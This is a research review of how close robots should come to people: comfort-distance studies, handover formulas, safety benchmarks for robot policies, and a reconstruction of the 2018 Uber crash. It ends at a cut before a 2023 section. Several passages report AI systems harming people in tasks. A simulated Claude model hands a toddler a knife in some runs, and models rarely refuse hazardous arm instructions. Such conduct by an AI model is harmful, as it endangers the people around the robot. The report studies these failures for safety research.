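| Intimate | Up to 0.45 m | Partners and close friends |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | Conversation between friends |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m | Conversation with other people |
| Public | Over 3.6 m | Speaking to an audience |

Hall (1963), in *A System for the Notation of Proxemic Behavior*, set out a code for recording how two people stand together. An observer notes eight things, including their posture, which way they face, whether they touch and how loudly they speak. Hall defined closeness partly by what people could do to each other, such as touching someone with an outstretched arm, which is possible from about 56 centimetres away. He got that figure from a "small sample of medium-sized persons" and told observers to adjust it for their own build. He based his distance zones on a small circle of friends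 who were upper-middle-class professionals in the eastern United States.

Hall expected his distances to vary between cultures. He began the research after noticing that a distance that felt close to an American might feel remote to an Arab. After 12 years of working with French people, one of his colleagues still hid behind his desk to stop them from standing too near. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), Hall argued that all people share the same senses but culture gives structure and meaning to what they perceive.

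Even among Hall's friends, no single boundary would work for a robot, because the right zone depends on who the two people are and what they are doing together. A component that used the zones would need information on whether the robot had come to talk, to deliver something or only to get past.

Camara and Fox (2022) give the best argument for a general rule. They extended a model of how self-driving cars and pedestrians interact at a crossing, and it reproduced the sizes of Hall's zones to within 1% and fitted several newer experiments with robots. If one model covers both roads and homes, the distances may have a common cause that engineers could program any robot to account for. But Hall's zones are typical distances, so a model that reproduces them may still be badly wrong about a particular person.

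### How much people differ

Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2005), in *The Influence of Subjects' Personality Traits on Personal Spatial Zones*, asked 28 adults at the University of Hertfordshire to walk as close to a robot as they felt comfortable, in a room furnished as a living room. The robot was 1.1 metres tall and looked like a machine. About 21% of the participants stopped in Hall's social zone and 39% in his personal zone. The other 40% went closer than 0.45 metres, a distance at which most people would allow only a partner or close friend.

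The robot then drove towards each person at about 1 metre per second until they told it to stop. Its safety system kept it at least 0.5 metres away, and 38% of people let it come that close. Walters and colleagues suggest that these people were not treating the robot as a social being. The researchers could judge distances from the video only to the nearest 0.25 metres, so the exact share of people on each side of the 0.45-metre boundary is uncertain.

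The distance people prefer depends partly on their experience. *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction* (Takayama and Pantofaru, 2009) tested 30 people and found that those who had owned pets or worked with robots were comfortable with less space. When the robot turned its head towards their faces, women wanted more room and men wanted less. In a later experiment with a humanoid called Wakamaru, being looked at made people stand farther away only if they disliked the robot. In *Come Closer* (2023), people stood nearer to an introverted robot than to an extroverted one.

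A household robot could learn each person's preferred distance and use it in more than one job. In *A long-term Human-Robot Proxemic study*, Walters, Oskoei and colleagues (2011) found that people's preferences changed mostly during the first two sessions and then stayed fairly steady for four weeks. Some people wanted more room for short periods, possibly because the robot had malfunctioned. A delivery robot can't learn the preferences of every stranger it passes, so it would need a default distance large enough for most of them.

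### The robot's arms, speed and direction

One way to choose that default is to measure how far away people stop a robot, then pick a distance that would satisfy a given share of them. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, did this with 41 people from a university community, whose average age was about 25. A humanoid 1.18 metres tall walked towards each person at 0.4 metres per second. The seated participants clicked a mouse to stop the robot when it was as close as they found comfortable. They did this with the robot's arms in four positions, in rooms 2.5 and 5 metres wide.

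| Arm position | Reach in front of the body | Average stopping distance, narrow room | Average stopping distance, wide room | Distance that would satisfy 80% of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 m | 0.62 m | 0.66 m | 0.88 m |
| Bent | 0.25 m | 0.68 m | 0.76 m | 1.18 m |
| Partly extended | 0.35 m | 0.76 m | 0.79 m | 1.26 m |
| Straight out | 0.45 m | 0.98 m | 0.98 m | 1.47 m |

People stopped the robot 31 to 36 centimetres farther away when its arms were straight out than when its arms were down. Since the arms reached forward 45 centimetres, the robot's hands were still 9 to 14 centimetres closer to the person than its front had been with the arms down. Much of the effect could therefore come from the robot's shape. A general component could account for this without information about the task, because a robot always has data on the position of its arms.

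Gao and colleagues also calculated that the robot could come within 1.10 metres of somebody and still satisfy 80% of people if it stopped, lowered its arms and then continued. With its arms straight out, it would have to stop at about 1.47 metres. Lowering the arms would work for a robot with empty hands, but one carrying a hot pan can't do that, so the component would at least need information about which movements the load allows.

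A robot can also measure its own speed, but the speed people prefer depends on how far away it passes. *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers* (Oechsner, Leusmann et al., 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a robot passed people at speeds from 0.35 to 1.7 metres per second. When it passed 0.6 metres away, people were most comfortable with the slowest speed. At 0.8 metres or more, they preferred 0.8 metres per second, because a slower robot kept them waiting. So slowing down is not always more considerate, and a component that used speed as an input would also need to consider distance.

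Direction also affects comfort. *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* reports that people were less comfortable when a robot passed behind them, so a circular zone around a person is the wrong shape. *How May I Serve You?*, by Dautenhahn, Walters and colleagues, found that when a robot fetched something for a seated person, most people disliked an approach from straight ahead and preferred one from the side. A component can calculate these angles from the positions of the robot and the person, but it also needs information about whether the robot is passing or delivering something, because a passing robot has no reason to approach the person.

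### Rooms, crowds and countries

Gao and colleagues found no clear effect of room size on where people stopped the robot. But participants were slightly less comfortable in the narrow room, and 36 of the 41 said the robot's closeness made them feel more constrained there. Their pupils were also wider there, which can indicate stress or closer attention. A robot that estimated comfort only from stopping distance would miss this difference.

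Strangers in a crowd often can't avoid being close to each other. The reference publisher EBSCO gives lifts and underground trains as examples. A robot that had to stay 1.2 metres from everyone could never enter a busy lift, another case of the freezing robot problem. A general component could use the robot's sensors to estimate how crowded a place is and reduce the distance accordingly. But whether the robot should squeeze in or wait for the next lift depends on how urgent its errand is.

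There is surprisingly little evidence about how culture affects the distance people prefer from robots, given how much Hall emphasised culture. Stratton and colleagues found differences between Michigan and Toulouse, but the robots were different too. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) compares 176 people in Germany with 169 in Japan, using an online survey about an autonomous cleaning robot. The survey was about what makes people accept such a robot's presence, not how far away it should stay. The variation among 28 people at one English university suggests that a default distance based on a national average would be wrong for many individuals.

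According to the German–Japanese survey, earlier research has also concentrated on people who use a robot, rather than those who merely encounter one. This is a serious gap for a component meant to protect bystanders. Participants in the stopping experiments watched the robot approach and knew they could halt it, unlike a cook who is busy at the stove. In *The Influence of Robot Descriptions and Distraction on Proxemics* (2025), people felt the most discomfort when they were distracted during the encounter and the least when they were not distracted at all. Distances from the stopping experiments may therefore be too short for bystanders.

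### Handing over the scissors

The robot's task affects the distance more directly. In *A personalized robot companion?*, Syrdal, Koay and colleagues had a robot approach 33 people for a conversation, for a physical task or for no interaction. In Hertfordshire trials of this kind, people let the robot come within an average of 49 centimetres for a physical task such as a handover, compared with 60 centimetres for a conversation or when it was just passing.

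The Hertfordshire researchers turned such differences into a simple sum. They start from an average distance of 57 centimetres, add 3 if the robot looks humanoid and subtract 7 if it is handing something over, so the distance for a humanoid robot handing something over is 53 centimetres. This is close to the single rule with separate inputs that a manufacturer would want, although one of the inputs is the task.

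Oechsner and colleagues studied handovers in more detail, with 48 people in a laboratory fitted out as a kitchen. A robot arm hanging from a rail brought each person nine objects, one at a time, and also approached with an empty gripper. After each approach, the participants adjusted its speed and stopping distance until both felt right. The researchers then related these choices to the object's perceived danger index, which runs from 0 to 100 and comes from an earlier survey about robots handling household objects. They fitted two straight lines, where D is the danger index:

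distance in centimetres = 15.2 + 0.144 × D

speed in centimetres per second = 73.3 − 0.105 × D

| Object | Danger index | Predicted distance | Predicted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge | 7.4 | 16 cm | 73 cm/s |
| Coffee cup | 34.7 | 20 cm | 70 cm/s |
| Scissors | 67.2 | 25 cm | 66 cm/s |
| Chef's knife | 70.8 | 25 cm | 66 cm/s |

All these distances are well inside Hall's intimate zone, so a component that kept robots out of that zone would rule out handovers.

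The danger index, for example, could be used as an input across tasks, because scissors look dangerous whether the robot is handing them over or putting them away. Oechsner and colleagues suggest using the formulas for all 153 objects in the earlier survey, but they tested only nine, and the formulas don't capture everything. People kept the empty gripper slightly farther away than the least dangerous objects, and several said it looked as if it might choke them.

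But the formulas apply only to the person receiving the object. The experiment provides no evidence that a robot handing scissors to the father may bring them within 25 centimetres of the child beside him, so the component still needs the instruction to tell which of them is the recipient.

Part of the gap between the 25 centimetres for scissors and the 53 centimetres from the Hertfordshire sum comes from how the researchers measured. The Hertfordshire distances are between the person's body and the robot's, excluding the robot's arms, while Oechsner and colleagues measured from the gripper to roughly the person's breastbone. Experiments also differ in when they measured. In their 2005 experiment, Walters and colleagues recorded where the robot was when somebody said "stop", and it often rolled on for another half a metre, whereas Gao and colleagues measured after the robot had stopped. For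 their meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had to obtain some of the data by email or estimate them from published figures. An engineer who copied a distance from one of these experiments into another robot could easily be wrong by half a metre.

### People often liked robots that came close

Surveys of preferred distance are based on the assumption that people care mainly about distance. The experiments with real people by Trepella and colleagues can be used to check this, because participants also rated the robot from 1 to 5 for safety, friendliness, smoothness and how well it anticipated them. The table gives the average minimum distance from the nearest person and the average of the four ratings in two of the most cramped scenarios.

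| Controller | Narrow turn, distance | Narrow turn, rating | Mixed room, distance | Mixed room, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA alone | 0.36 m | 2.70 | 0.25 m | 2.30 |
| DWA, Gaussian | 0.50 m | 3.05 | 0.23 m | 2.27 |
| DWA, social force | 0.83 m | 2.38 | 0.53 m | 3.70 |
| MPPI alone | 0.50 m | 3.85 | 0.27 m | 2.83 |
| MPPI, Gaussian | 0.47 m | 3.33 | 0.45 m | 3.54 |
| MPPI, social force | 0.52 m | 3.80 | 0.32 m | 2.78 |
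| ORCA | 0.60 m | 2.44 | 0.69 m | 2.83 |
| Social force model | 0.45 m | 3.45 | 0.78 m | 2.04 |

In the narrow turn, participants gave the lowest rating to the controller that kept farthest away. Across all eight controllers, the correlation between distance and rating was about −0.5 there and close to zero in the mixed room. Trepella and colleagues report that both the DWA and the MPPI controllers spent much of their time in the intimate zone in these two scenarios, yet participants often rated the MPPI controllers among the best. They conclude that people care about more than distance.

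This is good evidence against grading a robot by distance alone, but weaker evidence that people don't mind robots coming close, because the controllers also differed in other ways. DWA with the social-force cost kept its distance in the narrow turn partly by stopping in the passage, and participants gave it the lowest possible score for smoothness. They may have disliked the stopping and not cared much about the distance. After correction for multiple comparisons, the controllers differed significantly only in their smoothness ratings for the narrow turn.

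Distance did matter for one of the four ratings, safety. Controllers that kept farther away tended to be rated safer in two simpler scenarios, passing somebody in a hallway and crossing the paths of two people. A designer who looked only at the overall rating could miss this. The participants were 30 volunteers aged 20 to 40, most of them somewhat familiar with robots, and the robot never went faster than 0.6 metres per second. An elderly hospital patient might judge the same close pass very differently.

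The ratings also do not show that a close pass was safe. In the narrow turn, MPPI used alone had the highest rating, although it failed to complete two of its five runs.

### Comfort is a poor guide to injury

People can be comfortable with a robot that might hurt them. According to the formulas from the handover experiment, a person receiving a sponge would want the arm to approach at about 0.73 metres per second and stop 16 centimetres from their chest. At that speed, the robot in the earlier separation example would have to stay about 0.86 metres away, in case the person walked towards it. The handover may still have been safe, since engineers can make contact harmless by limiting the arm's speed and force, but the participants' comfort was not evidence that anyone had done so.

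People felt less comfortable with the humanoid in the narrow room than in the wide one, even though it walked just as slowly and stopped in the same way in both. Oechsner and colleagues recommend that a robot carrying a dangerous chemical approach slowly and stop farther away even if the transport is technically safe, because people will still be nervous.

Limits on force and speed have a firmer basis than comfort distances because they depend on the human body. The force needed to break a finger doesn't depend on whether someone lives in Germany or Japan, has owned a dog, or is used to the robot, although people may let a familiar robot come closer. A general component could therefore use the same injury limits in every home without knowing whether people found the robot polite. It would need to know which part of the body is at risk, whether the person is a child, and the weight and sharpness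 of what the robot is holding.

Gao and colleagues recommend adding their comfort distances on top of a separate, fixed limit for physical safety, based on the robot's shape, movement, brakes and sensors. A household could then ask its robot to come closer or stay farther away, but could not switch off the protection against injury.

Keeping perceived danger separate from actual danger matters most when the danger is invisible. The handover formulas rely on how dangerous an object seems, so they would let a robot bring a hot glass as close to somebody as a cold one.

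## Do more capable robot policies become safer around people?

Some robots hurt people through clumsiness. An arm that misses a cup may hit a hand behind it, and a robot that needs five attempts to clear a table spends longer beside a child. If skill removed most of these dangers, robots would not need a separate component for safety around people. But a robot could get better at moving a pan without getting better at noticing who is in the way. In that case, training for the task alone would never make it safe.

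### Why a success rate isn't enough

Suppose three policies each try to carry a plate across a kitchen 100 times while somebody is working there.

| Policy | Delivered the plate safely | Hit the person | Failed without hitting anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| C | 70 | 25 | 5 |

Policies A and B have the same success rate, but B hits the person eight times as often. C is the best at the task and still hits the person five times as often as A. If safety came with skill, collisions would fall as policies got better at the task, even when nobody had trained them to avoid people. A benchmark has to report the collision rate separately to show these differences.

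The comparison also depends on whether collisions are counted per attempt or per delivered plate. If the household makes the robot try again until the plate arrives, A will hit somebody about 0.1 times per delivered plate (5 ÷ 50) and C about 0.36 times. A very poor policy can have few collisions per attempt, because it rarely gets near anyone, and still have many per delivered plate.

Some benchmarks count a run as successful even if the robot hits something. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested six systems that follow written directions through simulated buildings, and found contact in 38.5–56.8% of their successful runs. The usual simulator lets a robot slide along whatever it hits. When collisions stopped the robot from moving forward, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. These collisions were with the building, but a success rate would hide collisions with people in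 the same way.

### Eight policies and a simulated hand

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026) tested eight VLAs on simulated tabletop tasks and tested whether two other models would refuse unsafe instructions. The benchmark has 75 tasks in five groups, and each group has five tasks at each of three difficulty levels.

| Group | What the robot has to do | What is new at the hardest level |
|---|---|---|
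| Grasping | Pick up objects by a suitable part | The objects' orientation |
| Human interaction | Do a job with a simulated person | The wording of the instruction |
| Tabletop avoidance | Work around objects on the table | The obstacles |
| Hand avoidance | Work around a hand holding an object in the air | The hand's pose and the object |
| Unsafe instructions | Refuse them | Subtle traps |

To produce training data, a person marked a few key positions for each task, such as where to grasp, and a planner called CuRobo found collision-free paths between them. After checking the results, the team had 19,664 safe demonstrations of 40 tasks. The 40 tasks were the easy and medium ones in the four groups that involve movement, so the policies were not trained on the hardest tasks.

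A run ends as soon as the robot breaks a safety rule, for example by touching something it must avoid. It counts as a success only if the robot finishes without breaking a rule. The table gives each policy's success rate in the two groups that involve people, averaged over the three levels.

| Policy | Human interaction | Hand avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85.6% | 55.1% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.8% | 51.8% |
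| VLA-JEPA | 74.6% | 48.2% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 72.7% | 50.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 72.2% | 51.6% |
| UniVLA | 37.6% | 22.4% |
| π0 | 25.6% | 2.9% |
| OpenVLA | 8.9% | 6.9% |

Policies that did well in one group generally did well in the other. This is weak evidence that skill and safety go together, because a success requires both and all eight policies learned from the same safe demonstrations. A network that imitates well will copy the careful detours as well as the grasps.

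The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 83.3–88.7% of human-interaction runs, depending on the level, but in only 51.3–58.7% of hand-avoidance runs. Only the hand-avoidance tasks resemble working near a bystander, because in the others the person is part of the job. The two groups of tasks also require different movements, and most hand-avoidance failures were not collisions, so the lower success rate does not show that VLAs are worse with bystanders than with users.

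Cui and colleagues report collision rates for the hardest hand-avoidance tasks, on which they also compared training with 50 and 500 demonstrations per task. The last column is what remains after subtracting successes and collisions.

| Method | Succeeded | Collided | Failed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 50 demonstrations | 48.9% | 12.7% | 38.4% |
| π0.5, 500 demonstrations | 51.3% | 10.0% | 38.7% |
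| OpenVLA-OFT, 500 demonstrations | 42.7% | 11.7% | 45.6% |
| CuRobo planner | 87.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

With ten times as many demonstrations, π0.5 collided less and succeeded slightly more, while its other failures stayed about the same. The drop in collisions was small, about four in roughly 150 runs, and could be due to chance. OpenVLA-OFT's collision rate fell more, from 20.0% to 11.7%. The extra demonstrations showed both how to do the task and how to avoid the hand, so neither result separates the effect of skill from the effect of safety training.

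The planner had an unfair advantage because the simulator gave it information that the policies had to work out from images. The planner's result still shows that the robot could do most of these tasks without touching the hand.

Many of the failures without collisions came from hesitation. The policies stopped too early, moved back and forth until time ran out, or got the arm into a position it couldn't easily leave. In other failures, the policy picked up the wrong object, usually one that looked like the right one. A policy can therefore be safe without being competent, as when it avoids the child but brings the wrong bowl.

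Changing the scene also raised π0.5's collision rate with little effect on its success rate. In the easiest tabletop-avoidance tasks, it succeeded in 58.0% of runs and collided in 2.7%. When the researchers rearranged the objects, its success rate barely changed, at 56.3%, but its collision rate more than doubled to 6.3%. Starting the arm from different positions raised both rates, to 60.3% and 4.7%. The obstacles were objects rather than people, and there were few collisions.

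### When the training contained nothing to avoid

Cui and colleagues also ran a control experiment that better separates skill from safety training. They trained two policies on demonstrations without obstacles, then tested them in the hazardous scenes.

| Policy and training | Succeeded | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no training on the benchmark | 0.7% | 75.7% |
| π0.5, demonstrations without obstacles | 18.7% | 60.3% |
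| OpenVLA-OFT, no training on the benchmark | 0.0% | 80.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, demonstrations without obstacles | 10.7% | 64.0% |

Learning the movements reduced collisions by about a fifth for both policies, but they still collided in most runs. After training with obstacles, π0.5 collided in only 10.0% of runs even on the hardest hand-avoidance tasks. The comparison is rough because the control results aren't broken down by group, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

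Training with obstacles also appears to have taught π0.5 to respond to the obstacles present rather than to repeat a fixed detour. In tests of the tabletop tasks without obstacles, it moved straight to the target, although the demonstrations had curved around obstacles.

These results don't show whether the response would carry over to a different kind of job. Every policy in the main comparison had trained on safe demonstrations of the same families of tasks it was tested on. The hardest levels changed the hand's pose, the obstacle or the wording, but Cui and colleagues didn't, for example, train a policy to avoid hands while moving bowls and then test it on pouring water. Results from one kind of task can be a poor guide to another. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), four policies exceeded a force limit of 200 newtons at rates of 15–23% in one group of tabletop tasks and 2.5–5% in another.

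The simulated hands were also an easier test than real people, because they stayed still or followed a fixed line or circle whatever the robot did. For π0.5, the moving hands were no harder than the stationary ones, possibly because a moving hand is out of the way some of the time.

### The most successful policy wasn't the safest

*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) puts a moving simulated person at the robot's table. The benchmark has 37 tasks, each with 100 test runs. The person might indicate what the robot should do, do part of the job, pick up something the robot needs, or work nearby. Touching the person counts as a failure.

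The researchers trained four policies on demonstrations with people present and compared them with two hand-built experts. Both experts had exact information about the objects and used the same grasps and motion planner, but only one had information about the person. The last column shows collisions divided by successes, as in the plate example.

| Method | Succeeded | Hit the person | Collisions per finished task |
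|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with information about the person | 99% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Expert without it | 48% | 29.9% | 0.6 |
| π0 | 19% | 20.7% | 1.1 |
| ACT | 10% | 10.2% | 1.0 |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 1.9 |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% | 3.6 |

Among the learned policies, π0 finished the most tasks but hit the person about twice as often as ACT, a smaller network trained only by imitation. SmolVLA finished the fewest and hit the person most often. Four policies are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison between π0 and ACT shows that the more successful policy is not always safer.

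Per finished task, π0 and ACT were about equally dangerous, and the two least successful policies were more dangerous. ACT kept farther from the person, with an average closest distance of 13.3 centimetres compared with 9.5 for π0. This may be because ACT was more careful or because it failed before it got close, and the figures are consistent with both.

The experts provide better evidence because they were equally able to handle objects. The expert without information about the person hit them in 29.9% of runs, more often than any learned policy, while the expert with full information never hit them. Good motor skills therefore did not protect people whose movements the robot didn't take into account. The expert with full information also knew what the person was doing and what remained of the job, so part of its advantage came from understanding the task.

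Even this expert came within 15.8 centimetres of the person on average. The factory separation formula in the earlier example required 36 centimetres from a robot that was barely moving. A robot sharing a small table with a person probably has to rely on limiting contact force, which Zhou and colleagues didn't measure.

### Learning the job alone, then meeting a person

Most robot policies learn from demonstrations in which nobody else is present. To test the effect of this, Zhou and colleagues trained ACT separately on each of 25 tasks, once with a simulated person present and once without. Both versions had 300 demonstrations per task.

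| Training | Nobody present | Person does part of the job | Person interrupts | Person works nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without people | 42% | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| With people | 41% | 18% | 8% | 19% |

The success rate of the policy trained without people fell by more than half when a person appeared, even if the person was only working nearby. Training with people present recovered a small part of that loss and barely lowered success when nobody was there. But the researchers didn't report collisions separately for this comparison, so the policy may have hit people, or it may have stopped because the scene was unfamiliar.

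They also tested one family of tasks on a real arm, with 30 trials per condition. A policy trained without people emptied a bin in 40% of trials when it was alone and in 13% when somebody did part of the job. Training with simulated people raised the 13% to 33%. Both versions failed every time somebody interrupted. The team didn't measure how close the real arm came to the person.

In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded collisions with a real person. They trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 to control a pair of robot arms, using about 200 demonstrations per task, recorded either with or without a person across the table. They then tested each policy 20 times per task with a person present. In one task, the robot sorted cans while the person sorted bottles. In another, the robot and the person packed separate boxes from the same pile of stationery. In both tasks, the person worked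 alongside the robot but had a separate job, so they were close to being a bystander.

Training with a person improved both policies, most of all in these side-by-side tasks, where it sharply reduced collisions. After this training, π0.5 pulled back in all 92 cases where the person's arm entered its workspace, and GR00T N1.6 did so in about 93% of 110 cases. Yet π0.5 still failed 35% of its sorting trials, so it was more reliable at giving way than at sorting.

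Including a person in the recordings wasn't enough by itself. In an early version of the sorting task, the robot's remote operators paused when somebody reached across, and the resulting policy often collided. The team then told the operators to pull the arms back decisively, and the policy learned to do the same. The policy's behaviour depended on which response the operators demonstrated, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that careful behaviour simply follows from skill.

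Training only on demonstrations with people also had a side effect. In a task where a person pointed to a container, the policy waited for the gesture even when nobody was there to make it. Combining demonstrations with and without people gave the best results in both settings, even without extra training steps. Song and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations without people improved the policy's handling of objects, while the others taught it how to behave around people. If so, safe behaviour may be separable from task competence, but they tested only two tasks this way.

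The learned behaviour was fairly robust to new people. Unfamiliar clothing and body shapes lowered the success rate by about 11 percentage points on average, mostly because the robot handled objects less well. It still generally gave way to people. With two people working at once, it avoided 44 of 46 potential collisions. The two failures happened when both people moved at the same time, which had never happened in training.

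### Models that know the danger but miss it

Policies built on larger models might be safer because those models contain a lot of knowledge about how people get hurt. The refusal tests in *LIBERO-Safety* give limited support for this. In these tests, two models designed for robots had to decide from a picture whether an instruction was safe to carry out.

| Model | Openly harmful | Physically dangerous | Subtle trap |
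|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBrain2.0 | 80% refused | 40% refused | 20% refused |
| RynnBrain-CoP | 56% refused | 72% refused | 36% refused |

RynnBrain-CoP, which reasons about physical consequences before answering, did better on the two harder kinds but refused fewer of the openly harmful instructions. Neither model was controlling an arm, so the rates don't show how either would move near a person.

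Newer general models have since controlled real robot arms. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a September test in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot model MolmoAct2 received five hazardous instructions. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. This suggests that whether a model refuses depends heavily on the request. The refusal counts don't measure how often the arms would have hurt anybody.

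*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) compares how five recent Claude models handled six everyday situations in text and in control of a simulated robot. In text, the models almost always behaved well. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The situations were designed to expose failures, so the 30% figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary homes. But the model's knowledge that toddlers shouldn't have knives was of little use when it failed to apply that knowledge to the scene.

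Judging contact from images is also difficult. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, 2026) tested whether three models could classify the current danger in video clips and warn of collisions before they happened. No model scored above 56% on either task, on a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms. A human expert scored 74% on the same clips. The models were worse at judging contact between the robot and its surroundings than the risk of contact with a person, but they were not reliable enough at either to serve as a safety monitor.

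### What a robot maker reports about its own models

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents it as the company's most capable VLA, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), the company reported a 96% success rate in a Mercedes-Benz trial of picking and packing parts, and reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules.

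Neither figure measures how often a robot touches somebody working beside it. The packing trial measured success at a job, and the jailbreak test measured resistance to malicious instructions, which has more to do with the user than with bystanders. A robot could resist every malicious instruction and still back into a colleague while carrying out a harmless one.

Hansen and Xu compared the company's July model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, with its predecessor on safety tests, and the newer model did better. This comparison is more directly relevant to the question, but it can't isolate the effect of skill because the two models differ in many ways, including any safety training. One of the tests was about detecting people, which is only part of avoiding them.

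A more useful report would add the collision rate for the same jobs and the number of times people came near the robot.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trained policies to several levels of skill without people and then measured how often each one hit a real person. Researchers could run a similar test with a household robot and a padded dummy that follows the same paths in every trial. They would train the robot to carry, wipe and pour with nobody present, and save the policy at several stages as it improved. If collisions with the dummy fell steadily across those stages, safety would come at least partly from skill.

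To test reuse, they would train three more policies to pour equally well:

| Recordings with people | What low collision rates while pouring would suggest |
|---|---|
| None | Skill at the job is enough |
| Carrying and wiping only | Careful behaviour carries over to a new job |
| Pouring as well | The robot can learn to be careful in that job |

The policy whose training recordings included people only in the other jobs matters most. If it were as safe as the policy trained to pour around people, a manufacturer could teach careful behaviour once and add new jobs without a person in every recording.

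Song and colleagues came close to this test. They trained π0.5 on 41 tasks with people and then taught it two new ones. On one of these, sorting cans, it needed only 50 new demonstrations to match a policy that had 200 but lacked the earlier training. However, the new demonstrations also included people, and much of the improvement came from handling objects better. As future work, they propose using new demonstrations that contain only the robot.

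The experiment would need far more trials than most robot studies run. A policy with no collisions in 20 trials could still have a true collision rate of almost 14%. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 5% would take about 430 trials per policy, and the rates that would matter in a home are much lower.

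## What accidents with robots and self-driving cars show

Self-driving cars travel far enough on public roads to have collisions that are too rare to show up in laboratory trials. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2025), reported that cars run by Alphabet's Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. When a self-driving car hits somebody, investigators can sometimes reconstruct what each part of the system did in the seconds before impact.

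They have done this in most detail for two crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023. Both cars used modular systems, and each had detected the pedestrian several seconds before hitting her.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash from the car's records.

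| Seconds before impact | What the software classed her as | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path | Continued at about 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere | Continued |
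| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Could no longer steer round her, and held off emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alarm and began a gradual slowdown |

The supervisor took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

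The perception stage gave each object a label, and the prediction stage used that label and the object's past positions to guess where it was heading. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded those positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman as a new object. When a label lasted long enough to predict movement, the system assumed that she would travel along the lane as a vehicle or a bicycle would. It never classed her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

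If she walked at 1.4 metres per second, she moved about 4 metres, roughly the width of a lane, between the first detection and the first "bicycle" label. A forecaster that kept her past positions could have projected her steady movement across the road without classifying her. Even the simple constant-velocity forecast that did well in Michigan and Toulouse might have been enough.

The car could still have stopped in time at that moment. It was about 48 metres from the point of impact and, ignoring any delay in the brakes, needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's own limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake.

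Another design decision made the crash worse. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than those limits allowed, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the supervisor to act. It didn't warn the supervisor when this second began. Uber had added the delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. If the limited braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the system slowed the car only gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

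The delay probably mattered a lot. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. If it had braked that hard from 1.2 seconds before impact, with a quarter of a second for the brakes to respond, it would have hit the woman at about 8 metres per second instead of 17.

The supervisor was a poor substitute for automatic braking because she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked away from the road for most of the 6 seconds before the crash.

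### The safety system Uber switched off

The Volvo had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands if both sent them.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations in the woman's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them, usually because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h. The true chance of avoiding her may have been lower, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the real car was travelling at about the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian braking was meant to work.

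The Uber crash is some of the best evidence from real accidents for a separate safety layer. Volvo had built its braking system independently of Uber's planner, and the system would probably have saved the woman's life. But the reasons for switching it off show that a separate safety layer still needs some shared engineering, such as brakes that give one system priority over the other.

Uber later changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking couldn't prevent a collision. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, though this is Uber's own estimate. The repair was simple to describe because investigators could identify which connection between the software's stages had failed.

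### San Francisco, 2023

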